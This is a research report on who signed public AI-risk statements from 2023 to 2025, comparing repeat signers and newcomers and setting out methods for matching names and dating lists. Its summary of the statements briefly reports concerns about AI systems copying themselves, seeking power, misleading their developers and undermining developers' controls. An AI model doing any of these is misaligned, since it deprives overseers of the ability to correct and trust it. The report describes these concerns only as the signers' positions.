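# Who Signs International AI Risk Statements: Repeat Signers and Newcomers, 2023 to 2025

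## The statements and two ways to read their signatures

Since 2023, scientists, company executives, former officials and public figures have signed public statements warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and asking governments and developers to prevent it. Each statement has a convener, the organisation that drafts or hosts the text and decides whom to ask to sign. Some conveners brought a few dozen experts together for several days, while others published a text online and collected names. The table lists seven statements from May 2023 to October 2025. Many people signed several of them. Supporters see a growing consensus in these signatures, while a less charitable observer sees one group of colleagues signing repeatedly.

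| Statement | Date | Convener | What the signers asked for | Signers at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No total in the press release |
| Dialogue at Ditchley, near Oxford | October 2023 | Four scientists, with three partner organisations | Registration and audits of powerful models; shutdown at red lines | 19 |
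| Dialogue in Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five specific red lines | 24 |
| Dialogue in Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | International emergency agreements; proof of safety from developers | 31 |
| Dialogue in Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, two Shanghai institutes | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research | 32 |
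| Red Lines call | 22 September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | 200+ people, 70 organisations |
| Superintelligence Statement | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | "Hundreds" |

### What the signers asked for

The extinction statement is one sentence long. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they proposed no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text was kept short to make it easier for people to raise the most severe risks in public, which they had found hard to do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,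 both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, economists, nuclear scientists and climate scientists among the signers.

Four of the seven statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (the Dialogues, or IDAIS), invitation-only meetings of Chinese, Western and other experts that each end in a signed text. Bengio convened the first with three colleagues: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, on 18–20 October 2023 according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies.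 They released their text on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The Ditchley signers wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, mandate independent audits, and define red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that Russell founded at Berkeley and a partner in the meeting.

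IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, sets out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take actions to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. AI systems also should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might cross one of the other four lines.

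The Venice signers proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. They also wanted developers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system has a low probability of causing harm. According to *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, earlier Dialogue texts had placed most of the danger in the future. The Shanghai signers said that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls. Concordia AI also noted that much of the rest of the Shanghai statement echoed the earlier texts. The organisers' list for Shanghai has 32 names, though TMTPost, a Chinese business outlet, reported at the time that "more than 20" experts had signed alongside Hinton.

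The last two statements went to a much wider group. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Red Lines call at the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting. According to the launch release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the more than 200 individual signers included nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. They asked for an enforceable agreement but did not specify what the red lines should be. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples, such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but says the campaign endorses none in particular.

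A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would hold until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) put the signers in the hundreds, but its headline misstated their demand. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a person across many tasks, and the signers had not asked anyone to stop building that.

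### Why unofficial talks end in a signed text

The Dialogues belong to the tradition of Track II diplomacy. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines Track 1 as official diplomacy between governments. In Track 1.5, officials and outside experts meet less formally, and in Track II only non-governmental experts take part. In Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*, the former American diplomat Joseph Montville dates the term to a magazine article he wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson in 1981–82.

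Track II talks are attractive because participants don't have to defend a government's position. They usually know their government's views, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out, but they can speak for themselves, and their ideas may later reach officials. The Dialogues have a famous model in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

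The Dialogues fit the Track II label a little loosely. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, and the IDAIS website describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai sessions. Still, most signers were academics, researchers or people from companies, and none could make commitments on behalf of a state.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement, helps explain why a meeting would publish a signed text even if its purpose is private talk. Guest, Aird and Heide expected much of the influence of such meetings to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. They advised organisers never to reveal who had said what, and to consider keeping even the attendance list confidential. But they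 also saw a case for a public readout, based on common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know.

Officials in Washington and Beijing might each accept burdensome safety rules if the other side did the same, but hold back because they believe the other side does not take the danger seriously. A text signed by experts from both countries weakens that belief, and because the text is public, each side can see that the other has read it too. Naming the signers helps because, as Guest and colleagues conceded in their guide, a readout without names would attract less attention. Fynn Heide, the guide's third author, signed the Ditchley statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the Dialogues, so the guide is a fair indication of what the organisers hoped to achieve.

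Governments seem to read the Dialogue statements, though the evidence is thin. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference when writing policy. Zhang is a founder of the series and so not a neutral source. The ITU's report cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, which is modest outside support.

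The introductions to both mass statements, the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 Superintelligence Statement, give the aim of creating "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who hold the view in question. The shared phrase suggests that one convener borrowed from the other. It also includes a claim that the number is growing, which anyone can check against the lists of names.

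### A broadening consensus or a busy network

On one reading, the statements record a broadening consensus. A few computer scientists raised the alarm, evidence accumulated, and people with different training and loyalties came to agree. If so, the share of newcomers, people who signed none of the earlier statements, should grow with each new list. They should come from more professions, countries and political camps than before. The conveners should also have found them by separate routes, not all through the same few friends.

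The conveners describe their own lists this way. The organisers of the Red Lines call presented it as a move beyond AI science into economics, human rights and diplomacy. Hardin (2026) calls the coalition politically diverse in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's launch release (which now carries a later date on its website). The names support this description. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, appears with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and evangelical leaders appear with a papal adviser. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* gives a smaller example. After the Beijing Dialogue, it singled out two signers, Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, because neither had previously voiced major concern about the risks of the most advanced systems. The newsletter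 added that their signatures did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure.

The network reading focuses on the people who invite others to sign. On this reading, a small transnational group, whose members know one another from conferences, boards and joint papers, produces one statement after another. We would then expect a stable core to sign every statement in a set, the same conveners to be behind texts that look separate, and most newcomers to have been asked to sign by someone already on the list. The Decoder's headline *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reflects this reading. It refers to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Some evidence supports the network reading. CHAI was a partner at Ditchley in 2023 and a co-organiser of the Red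 Lines call two years later. When the Dialogues met for a fifth time, in London in 2026, the same four founders sat in the front row of the group photograph in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

These patterns may have innocent explanations. Guest and colleagues told organisers to pick participants who would engage constructively, such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. They also weighed the new relationships that turnover creates against the trust that builds when people return. A stable core in a Track II series may simply mean that the organisers followed good practice. Following this advice does make the signatures weaker evidence, because a convener who invites people already worried about AI has settled part of the outcome before the meeting opens. Sincere conviction would also produce repeat signing,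 since someone who believed in 2023 that AI might end humanity, and still believed it in 2025, had good reason to sign again.

A single signature often fits both readings. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, joined the Venice Dialogue on its second day as one of the policymakers to whom the scientists presented their text. She signed the Venice statement and, a year later, the Red Lines call and the Superintelligence Statement. It is accurate to describe her both as a human rights lawyer from outside the field whom the argument persuaded and as a guest whom the core brought in and who kept signing.

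What holds for Robinson can hold for whole lists, because a core of repeat signers can remain while the number of other signers grows. If the same 20 people sign a statement with 25 names and later one with 200, the share of signers outside the core rises from 20% to 90%, even though nobody has left the core. These two lists would fit both the broadening reading, because most of the later signers are new, and the network reading, because the core is stable. Deciding between the readings therefore requires knowing how large each list was and who asked whom to sign, as well as the newcomers' share.

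The difference matters to a minister or journalist who hears that "scientists agree". If seven statements come from largely separate groups, even the seventh is new evidence that should move an open-minded reader, but if they all come from one group, the seventh mostly confirms that the group has not changed its mind. Publicity tends to obscure this difference. Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice meeting, presented its text as the first consensus of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, although the Ditchley signers had called AI safety a global public good eleven months earlier. At the launch of the Superintelligence Statement, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do, including several very eminent ones, but a list of signers cannot show how many experts would have refused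 to sign.

Dismissing the signatures as the work of a clique would also be a mistake, because it ignores the laureates and former heads of government who had no obvious need of the network's approval. How the signatures are read matters most where the Dialogues' organisers hoped to have the most effect. An American official who uses the Chinese names to judge what Beijing's experts think needs to know whether those signers represent a wide body of opinion or a dozen people who travel to the same meetings. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and warned that this might limit what they could say. Their signatures could therefore have more influence in Beijing but be a less reliable guide to what the signers privately believe.

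## Building comparable lists of signers

It is easy to miscount repeat signers when comparing names on two lists, because the lists keep growing after launch, each convener admits signers under its own rules, and one person may appear as Tang Jie on one list and Jie Tang on another. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by first choosing the statements, then saving a dated copy of each list, recording how names get onto it, matching the names, and only then coding each person's profession, country and employer.

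### Choosing the statements and saving the lists

The choice of statements can decide the result, so it has to be made before any counting. A scientist who signed at all four Dialogues has endorsed four texts for much the same organisers. Counting each Dialogue separately makes the signers look like a small network, while merging the four into one and adding a few petitions that anyone can sign makes them look like a broad movement. Both choices are defensible, so it is safest to count the Dialogues both ways and hold back the 2026 statements to test any pattern that emerges.

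The order of the statements also matters, because it determines who counts as a newcomer, but it can be hard to establish even from a convener's own website. The Superintelligence Statement came out on 22 October 2025. A Future of Life Institute index of open letters dates it to 22 September, the day the Red Lines call launched, so anyone relying on the index could not tell which of the two texts a person had signed first. The launch release by Hardin announces the statement "today" but is dated 27 March 2026, which would place the statement five months too late.

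Lists on the web also change without notice, so each saved copy needs a date. The Global Call for AI Red Lines claimed more than 300 "prominent figures" and more than 90 organisations on a later version of its main page, up from about 200 and 70 at launch. The organisers wrote that version after a 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and before a UN meeting due in Geneva in July, so it dates from the first half of 2026. Comparing this later list with another statement's launch list would mix two different stages of recruitment.

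A saved copy may also miss names. The Center for AI Safety's page loads several hundred signers of the extinction statement and then a "Show More" button, where an automatic copy stops. A name in the copy is good evidence that the person signed, but people missing from it may also have signed. Any overlap counted from such a copy is a minimum, and some apparent newcomers on later lists will be earlier signers whose names were below the button.

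Other copies are less complete. A July 2026 copy of the Superintelligence Statement's website shows a running total but no names. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, labels each person with the meetings whose statements they signed. Although 32 people signed in Shanghai, only the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying has a label for that meeting.

### How a name gets onto each list

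The conveners' rules range from a closed guest list to an open web form.

| Statement | Who can sign | How the convener checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | Invited experts and the organisers' own staff | No published procedure |
| Extinction statement | Experts and public figures, partly through a web form | Email confirmation or personal contact |
| Red Lines call | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" | Staff review and a confirmation email |
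| Superintelligence Statement | Any member of the public | Email check, spam and duplicate filters, staff review |

Staff are easy to overlook on the Dialogue lists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes the signers of all four statements. Of the 31 signers in Venice, four worked for the Safe AI Forum and a fifth was the president of its co-host, the Berggruen Institute. All five may agree with the whole text, but their signatures are not evidence that the argument persuaded anyone outside the organising group. The Red Lines organisers were more open about their own involvement. Their main page displays 65 people and labels three of them "Organizer" or "Lead Organizer". A researcher can add a column marking staff to every list, then count signers with and without them.

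Written rules may also differ from practice. The Red Lines main page shows 65 featured signers, whom the convener chose to display, and most of them plainly have "significant standing". The longer list, in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, includes members of the European Parliament and many professors, but also a parish priest, a banker, high-school students and several people listed by first name only. The organisers say they review every submission before publication. Judging by the names, the review mainly keeps out fakes and abuse, and the condition about standing describes the featured signers much better than the other signers.

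When signatures are poorly checked, a list can include people who never signed. The best-known case is the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates were at the top of the letter's list of signers before the press embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, told the outlet that both signatures were fake. He said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out, but Altman's name then appeared again.

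Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, reported that the roughly 1,800 signatures then on the letter had also included false ones for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

These forgeries could still distort a count of repeat signers. Altman and Gates both signed the extinction statement, which was published two months after the pause letter. Someone working from an early copy of the letter would count them as repeat signers, although their signatures on it were fake. Famous people tend to object when their names are used falsely, so those entries are discovered, but a false entry under an obscure name might stay on a list for years.

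The Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking for signatures on its open letters. Every published signature goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. The institute reserves the word "verified" for signatures it has also confirmed through direct contact with the person or a public declaration that they signed. A careful comparison should use the "verified" label where it is available, because an email check alone shows only that somebody controls an address.

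### Why the totals cannot be compared

The Superintelligence Statement launched with about 800 names. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000, in a post reproduced in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a total of 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and around the end of October the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 in its newsletter. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter has "over 65,000" in the headline and "almost 65,000" in the text. It was published three weeks before a deadline of 21 November, so this figure dates from about 31 October.

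Later signature counts differ, with 71,390 on the July 2026 copy of the statement's website and 134,015 in the institute's index of open letters. The index lists a declaration dated 24 March 2026, so its count cannot be older than that.

The lower number, 71,390, is harder to date. The Future of Life Institute notes beside it that 5,000 of the signatures came from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaigning group. Without them the total would be 66,390, very close to the total at the end of October 2025. Most likely, 71,390 dates from late 2025, and either the website's counter had stopped updating or the copy preserved an old value. Alternatively, the two pages may count different things. Either way, the latest total with a firm earliest date is 134,015, from some time after 24 March 2026. That is nearly 170 times the number at launch, for the same two-part demand.

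A raw total of signers is the number of people asked multiplied by the share who agreed, and none of the conveners publishes the number asked. Suppose the organisers in Shanghai asked 40 people and 32 signed, and two million people saw the Superintelligence Statement and 134,015 signed. (The 40 and the two million are invented.) The second total would be about 4,000 times the first, but the share agreeing would be under 7%, compared with 80% in Shanghai. Even comparing the shares would be unfair, because the people in Shanghai had been invited as suitable participants, and most visitors to a website leave without doing anything.

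Totals vary almost as much between statements from the same host. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former leaders, published a letter asking governments to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The institute's index lists 2,672 signatures for the letter, about a fiftieth of the number for the Superintelligence Statement. The gap probably owes more to publicity and the effort put into collecting names than to how many people worry about each subject.

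A fairer comparison uses similar groups of signers from each statement. For a Dialogue, this can be the whole list, since the organisers invited everyone on it. For the Superintelligence Statement, the 800 or so names at launch are a better match than the later total, because the institute had gathered them before the public could join. A more selective option is to compare only featured signers. Mowshowitz found only ten names before the first break on the statement's front page, when more than 32,000 people had signed. Conveners feature the people they expect to impress readers, so a comparison of featured signers measures overlap among prominent people and should be labelled that way.

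### Matching the names

Exact matching fails most often with Chinese names, because some lists put the family name first and others put it last. The chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu is "Tang Jie" on the Dialogue list for Venice and "Jie Tang" on the Red Lines list, which also uses the company's newer name, Z.ai. The longer Red Lines list mixes the two orders, with the family name last in "Jie Tang" and first in "Huang Tiejun".

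IDAIS lists three people as HongJiang Zhang, Zhongyuan Wang and Yaodong Yang for Beijing, and as Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong for Venice. A program that matches only identically written names would count all three as newcomers in Venice. This would raise the newcomers' share of that short list by almost ten percentage points, compared with one point on a list of 300 names. It would also make the Chinese group look newer than it was, which would favour the reading that the pool of signers is broadening.

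Chinese characters settle many cases in which a signer's name has more than one spelling, and the Dialogue organisers print them beside most of the Chinese names. For example, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Andrew Yao as "Andrew Chi-Chih Yao". "Chi-Chih" is an older spelling of the given name that modern transcription writes as "Qizhi", but the characters are the same for both. Without them, a researcher has to try several spellings. One short Tsinghua University news item about the London Dialogue uses both "Zhang Ya-Qin" and "Zhang Yaqin".

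European names cause smaller problems of the same kind. The founder of The Future Society, one of the Red Lines conveners, is "Nico Miailhe" on the extinction statement and "Nicolas Miailhe" on the Red Lines call. His colleague Moës is "Nicolas" in 2023 and "Nick" in 2025. The later list also omits one of a Brazilian diplomat's surnames and adds accents to several Spanish signers' names.

Loosening the rules to catch such variants can merge different people. A program that tolerates one missing letter would merge Xin Chen, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed at the Dialogues, with Xi Chen, a Yale professor of health policy who signed the Red Lines call. Requiring a matching employer as well would prevent this, but it would count a signer who changed jobs between statements as two people. Robert Trager, for example, was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, when he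 signed the extinction statement, and directed an AI governance centre at Oxford by the time he signed the Red Lines call.

A practical method is to have a program propose matches and a person check each doubtful one against other evidence, such as the name in Chinese characters, a field of work or a published CV. For example, Trager's field of work links the two entries even though the universities differ. If doubt remains, it is best to mark the match as probable and report the count with and without it.

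Each list also needs checking for duplicates. The longer Red Lines list includes Zhimin Zhao of Queen's University twice, once as a PhD student and once as a researcher. Christian Caracas, a lawyer with a German title, also appears twice, once with a middle name. Among the organisations, a Bangladeshi network of NGOs appears twice. A few duplicates make little difference to a list of several hundred, but they show that a staff review does not guarantee one entry per signer.

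Abbreviations of organisations can also produce false matches. The Safe AI Forum and the Safe AI Fund both call themselves SAIF. The Fund endorsed the Red Lines call as an organisation, so anyone searching for the abbreviation would conclude that the Forum, which organises the Dialogues, had officially joined. The Forum appears there only as the employer of Isabella Duan, a researcher who signed as an individual. Similarly, the only signer of the extinction statement with "CHAI" after his employer's name led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which is unrelated to Russell's research centre at Berkeley, also known as CHAI.

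### Coding profession, country and employer

Once each person has a single entry, the researcher can record their profession. The conveners' own categories are a poor basis for this. The Center for AI Safety sorted signers of the extinction statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It put a director of marketing science at Meta in the first group and Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, in the second. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic are listed as AI scientists, but the head of OpenAI is not. A few signers have no category. To find out whether the range of professions widened between 2023 and 2025, a researcher needs to apply one scheme to every list and allow a person to belong to two groups.

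Country is harder to record because it can mean a signer's nationality, place of work or employer's home country. One signer of the extinction statement was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese company. Chen Xin, the Zurich student, has a Chinese name and attended a Swiss university. Names don't establish citizenship, and few lists give it, so the most workable choice is the country of the institution where a person worked on the day of signing. This will sometimes understate how many people on a list grew up or trained in China.

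The words "on the day of signing" matter because the Dialogue organisers have updated old entries. Their list for the Beijing meeting of March 2024 describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, though he did not win the prize until seven months later. It lists the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University, while the organisers' account of the same meeting calls her a University of Toronto professor. Texts from the time are a better guide to job titles, and CHAI's press text can be used to check those for the first meeting.

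Employers need the most care because they can reveal a link to a convener. On the extinction statement, Max Tegmark is a professor at MIT, Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype and Victoria Krakovna is a researcher at Google DeepMind. These descriptions are accurate, but on the Red Lines lists Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, and Tallinn and Krakovna are also co-founders of it. Someone coding the 2023 list from its job titles alone would miss this connection, which bears directly on the network reading. Coders can avoid this by gathering every affiliation a person has on any list and checking when each began.

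Listing a signer's employer does not show that the employer agrees with the statement. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release for the extinction statement that no leaders of Meta had signed, yet at least two Meta employees are on the list. The Red Lines call lists organisations separately from individual signers, and researchers should preserve that separation.

### What a signature records

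People who attended a meeting did not necessarily sign its text. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees of the Shanghai Dialogue. His laboratory was a partner in the event and two of its scientists signed, but he is not on the list of signers. He may have declined or left before the text was ready, or the list may be wrong. The organisers' records also conflict over who signed in Venice. Zhou cannot count as a signer on this evidence.

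People may also sign without attending. Yoshua Bengio is third on the Shanghai list, but the organisers did not mention him among the prominent people at the meeting. They would probably have named a founder of the series if he had been there, so he may well have signed remotely. For these reasons, a photograph or a report of who was in the room cannot replace the list of signers.

Signers endorse only the text they sign, not the convener's other material. The Red Lines organisers warn that their answers to common questions may not match every signer's views, and the specific examples, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, appear in those answers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) has a similar disclaimer. The economist Joseph Stiglitz asked only for an agreement on red lines, so recording him as a supporter of each example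 on the Red Lines website would be a mistake.

Signers do not always agree with every word of the text. Mowshowitz reported that Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the Superintelligence Statement although he would have written a different one. Lists of signers usually don't record such reservations, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a 2026 text, includes one. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support of its animating vision" and added, beside its name, that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. A spreadsheet with one row per signer would need a notes column to preserve that comment.

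## Counting repeat signers within the Dialogues

The Dialogue statements are the easiest to compare because their lists of signers are short and all come from one series of meetings. The organisers' lists for the first four meetings contain 106 signatures from 58 people, counting different spellings of a name as one person.

### The first count

Newcomers are signers who are not on any earlier Dialogue list. Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 11 had also signed at Ditchley and 13 were new. In Venice, 15 of the 31 signers were not among the 32 different people on the first two lists. In Shanghai, 11 of the 32 signers were not among the 47 different people on the first three.

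The newcomers' share therefore fell from 54% to 48% and then to 34%. Much of the fall is arithmetic, because the number of earlier signers grew from 19 before Beijing to 47 before Shanghai. A more direct check on whether the group was closing is how many people on each list signed the next one. This was 11 of 19 after Ditchley, 15 of 24 after Beijing and 18 of 31 after Venice, or close to 60% every time. The newcomers' share also fell because the lists stopped growing (Shanghai had one more name than Venice) and a few people who had missed a meeting came back.

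The numbers are also small. If four of the repeat signers in Shanghai had been newcomers, the share there would have been 47%, about the same as in Venice.

Of the 58 people, 30 signed once, 14 signed twice, eight signed three times and six signed all four statements. Most people signed only once, which suggests breadth, but the 28 repeat signers supplied 76 of the 106 signatures, or 72%, which suggests a network. The number of one-time signers slightly understates the network, because the 11 newcomers in Shanghai had no later meeting before 2026 at which to sign again. Among the 47 people who had signed before Shanghai, 28 signed at least once more.

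### The core and three disputed signers

The six people on all four lists are Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Yao, Bengio and Russell are three of the four founders. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised the first meeting. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project. Hadfield is the only one of the six who neither founded the series nor works for the organisations that run it.

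The fourth founder, Ya-Qin Zhang, is on the lists for Ditchley, Beijing and Shanghai but not Venice. However, the records that label each signer by meeting include a Venice label for Zhang. If that label is right, the core has seven members.

Zhang probably did sign the Venice statement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* lists him among the four conveners in Venice and quotes him praising the statements. His own institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), published two accounts of the meeting. The English one, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), includes him among the scientists who convened there and says that "the scientists" signed the statement. The Chinese one, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), puts his name in the headline beside the statement's message. Neither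 is independent evidence, because the Chinese account is a reprint from the Safe AI Forum and the English one closely follows the organisers' wording. Still, an institute would be unlikely to advertise its director's part in a statement he had declined to sign, so the simpler explanation is that a web page omitted his name.

The second disputed signer is Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Song is on the lists for Ditchley and Beijing and also has a label for Venice, but the accounts of the Venice meeting don't mention her. The third is Conor McGurk, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum with Heide. McGurk is only on the Venice list but has labels for Ditchley, Beijing and Venice.

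McGurk's Ditchley label is almost certainly wrong. CHAI published the statement in October 2023 with 19 signers, and McGurk was not one of them. The ITU's report lists the same 19 names. McGurk's three labels are identical to Heide's, so someone may have copied them from one co-founder to the other. This mistake is also a reason to be wary of Song's label, which has no other support.

None of this changes the result much. Adding Zhang to the Venice list lowers the newcomers' share there from 48% to 47%. Accepting every disputed label, including the one that is almost certainly wrong, would put the newcomers' share at 52% in Beijing, 42% in Venice and 34% in Shanghai. The number of people stays at 58, because all three are already on at least one list. The dispute matters more for the core, where one name determines whether it includes three founders or all four.

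### Staff, founders and the two sides of the table

Five of the 58 signers worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI: Gleave, Heide, McGurk, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan. Together they signed 13 times. This group includes Heide for the first meeting because he was its press contact and had a FAR.AI email address, although his job title then was research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

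The table repeats the count without these five people, then without the four founders as well. The last two rows divide all signers, including staff, by the country of their institution. Chen Xin, the doctoral student in Zurich, therefore counts as based outside China. All figures follow the organisers' lists and do not count Zhang among the Venice signers.

| Signers counted | Newcomers in Beijing | Newcomers in Venice | Newcomers in Shanghai |
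|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13 of 24 (54%) | 15 of 31 (48%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Without staff | 13 of 22 (59%) | 12 of 26 (46%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Without staff or founders | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Based in China | 9 of 13 (69%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Based elsewhere | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

The fall remains when the staff are excluded, though it is smaller between Venice and Shanghai. When the founders are excluded too, nearly half of those who signed in Shanghai, the fourth meeting in less than two years, were new. Hadfield is then the only member of the core who remains.

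The last two rows show that newcomers were mostly from the host's side. In Beijing and Shanghai, more than half of the signers based in China were new, while most of the visitors had signed before. In Venice it was the other way round. Of the 39 newcomers, 28 were from the host's side, if everyone based outside China counts as a host in Venice.

One practical reason for this is that it is much easier to invite a professor from across town than to fly one in from another continent, and organisers paying for a long flight tend to pick someone they know. At least four of the eight Chinese newcomers in Shanghai had posts at institutions in that city. The overall decline from 54% to 34% thus combines two series that rise and fall in opposite directions, and neither looks much like a group steadily closing to newcomers. Only the 18% figure for visitors to Shanghai fits that description. Three of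 the 17 signers from outside China were new, and one of those was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which convened the extinction statement.

Repeat signing was slightly more common outside China, where 17 of 33 signers signed more than once, compared with 11 of 25 in China. Seven people with posts at Tsinghua University supplied 17 of the 43 signatures from China, or 40%.

### Who the newcomers were

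The largest group from business joined in Beijing. Besides Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, the newcomers included Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI, and Edward Tian, who chairs an investment firm. Two more, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, were leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes how the scientists also met senior officials and chief executives on the second day, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. Lee's name is not on the statement. Hinton, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who leads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, also joined in Beijing.

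The newcomers who mattered most for the later lists came from policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of governance, first signed in Beijing and then in both Venice and Shanghai, as did Hinton and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute whose president signed in Venice, Xue is an important outside adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. Fu, Xue and Yao are also leading figures in CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed to have the government's support, though the exact relationship is unclear. These three are very useful repeat signers for organisers who want their text to reach officials in Beijing.

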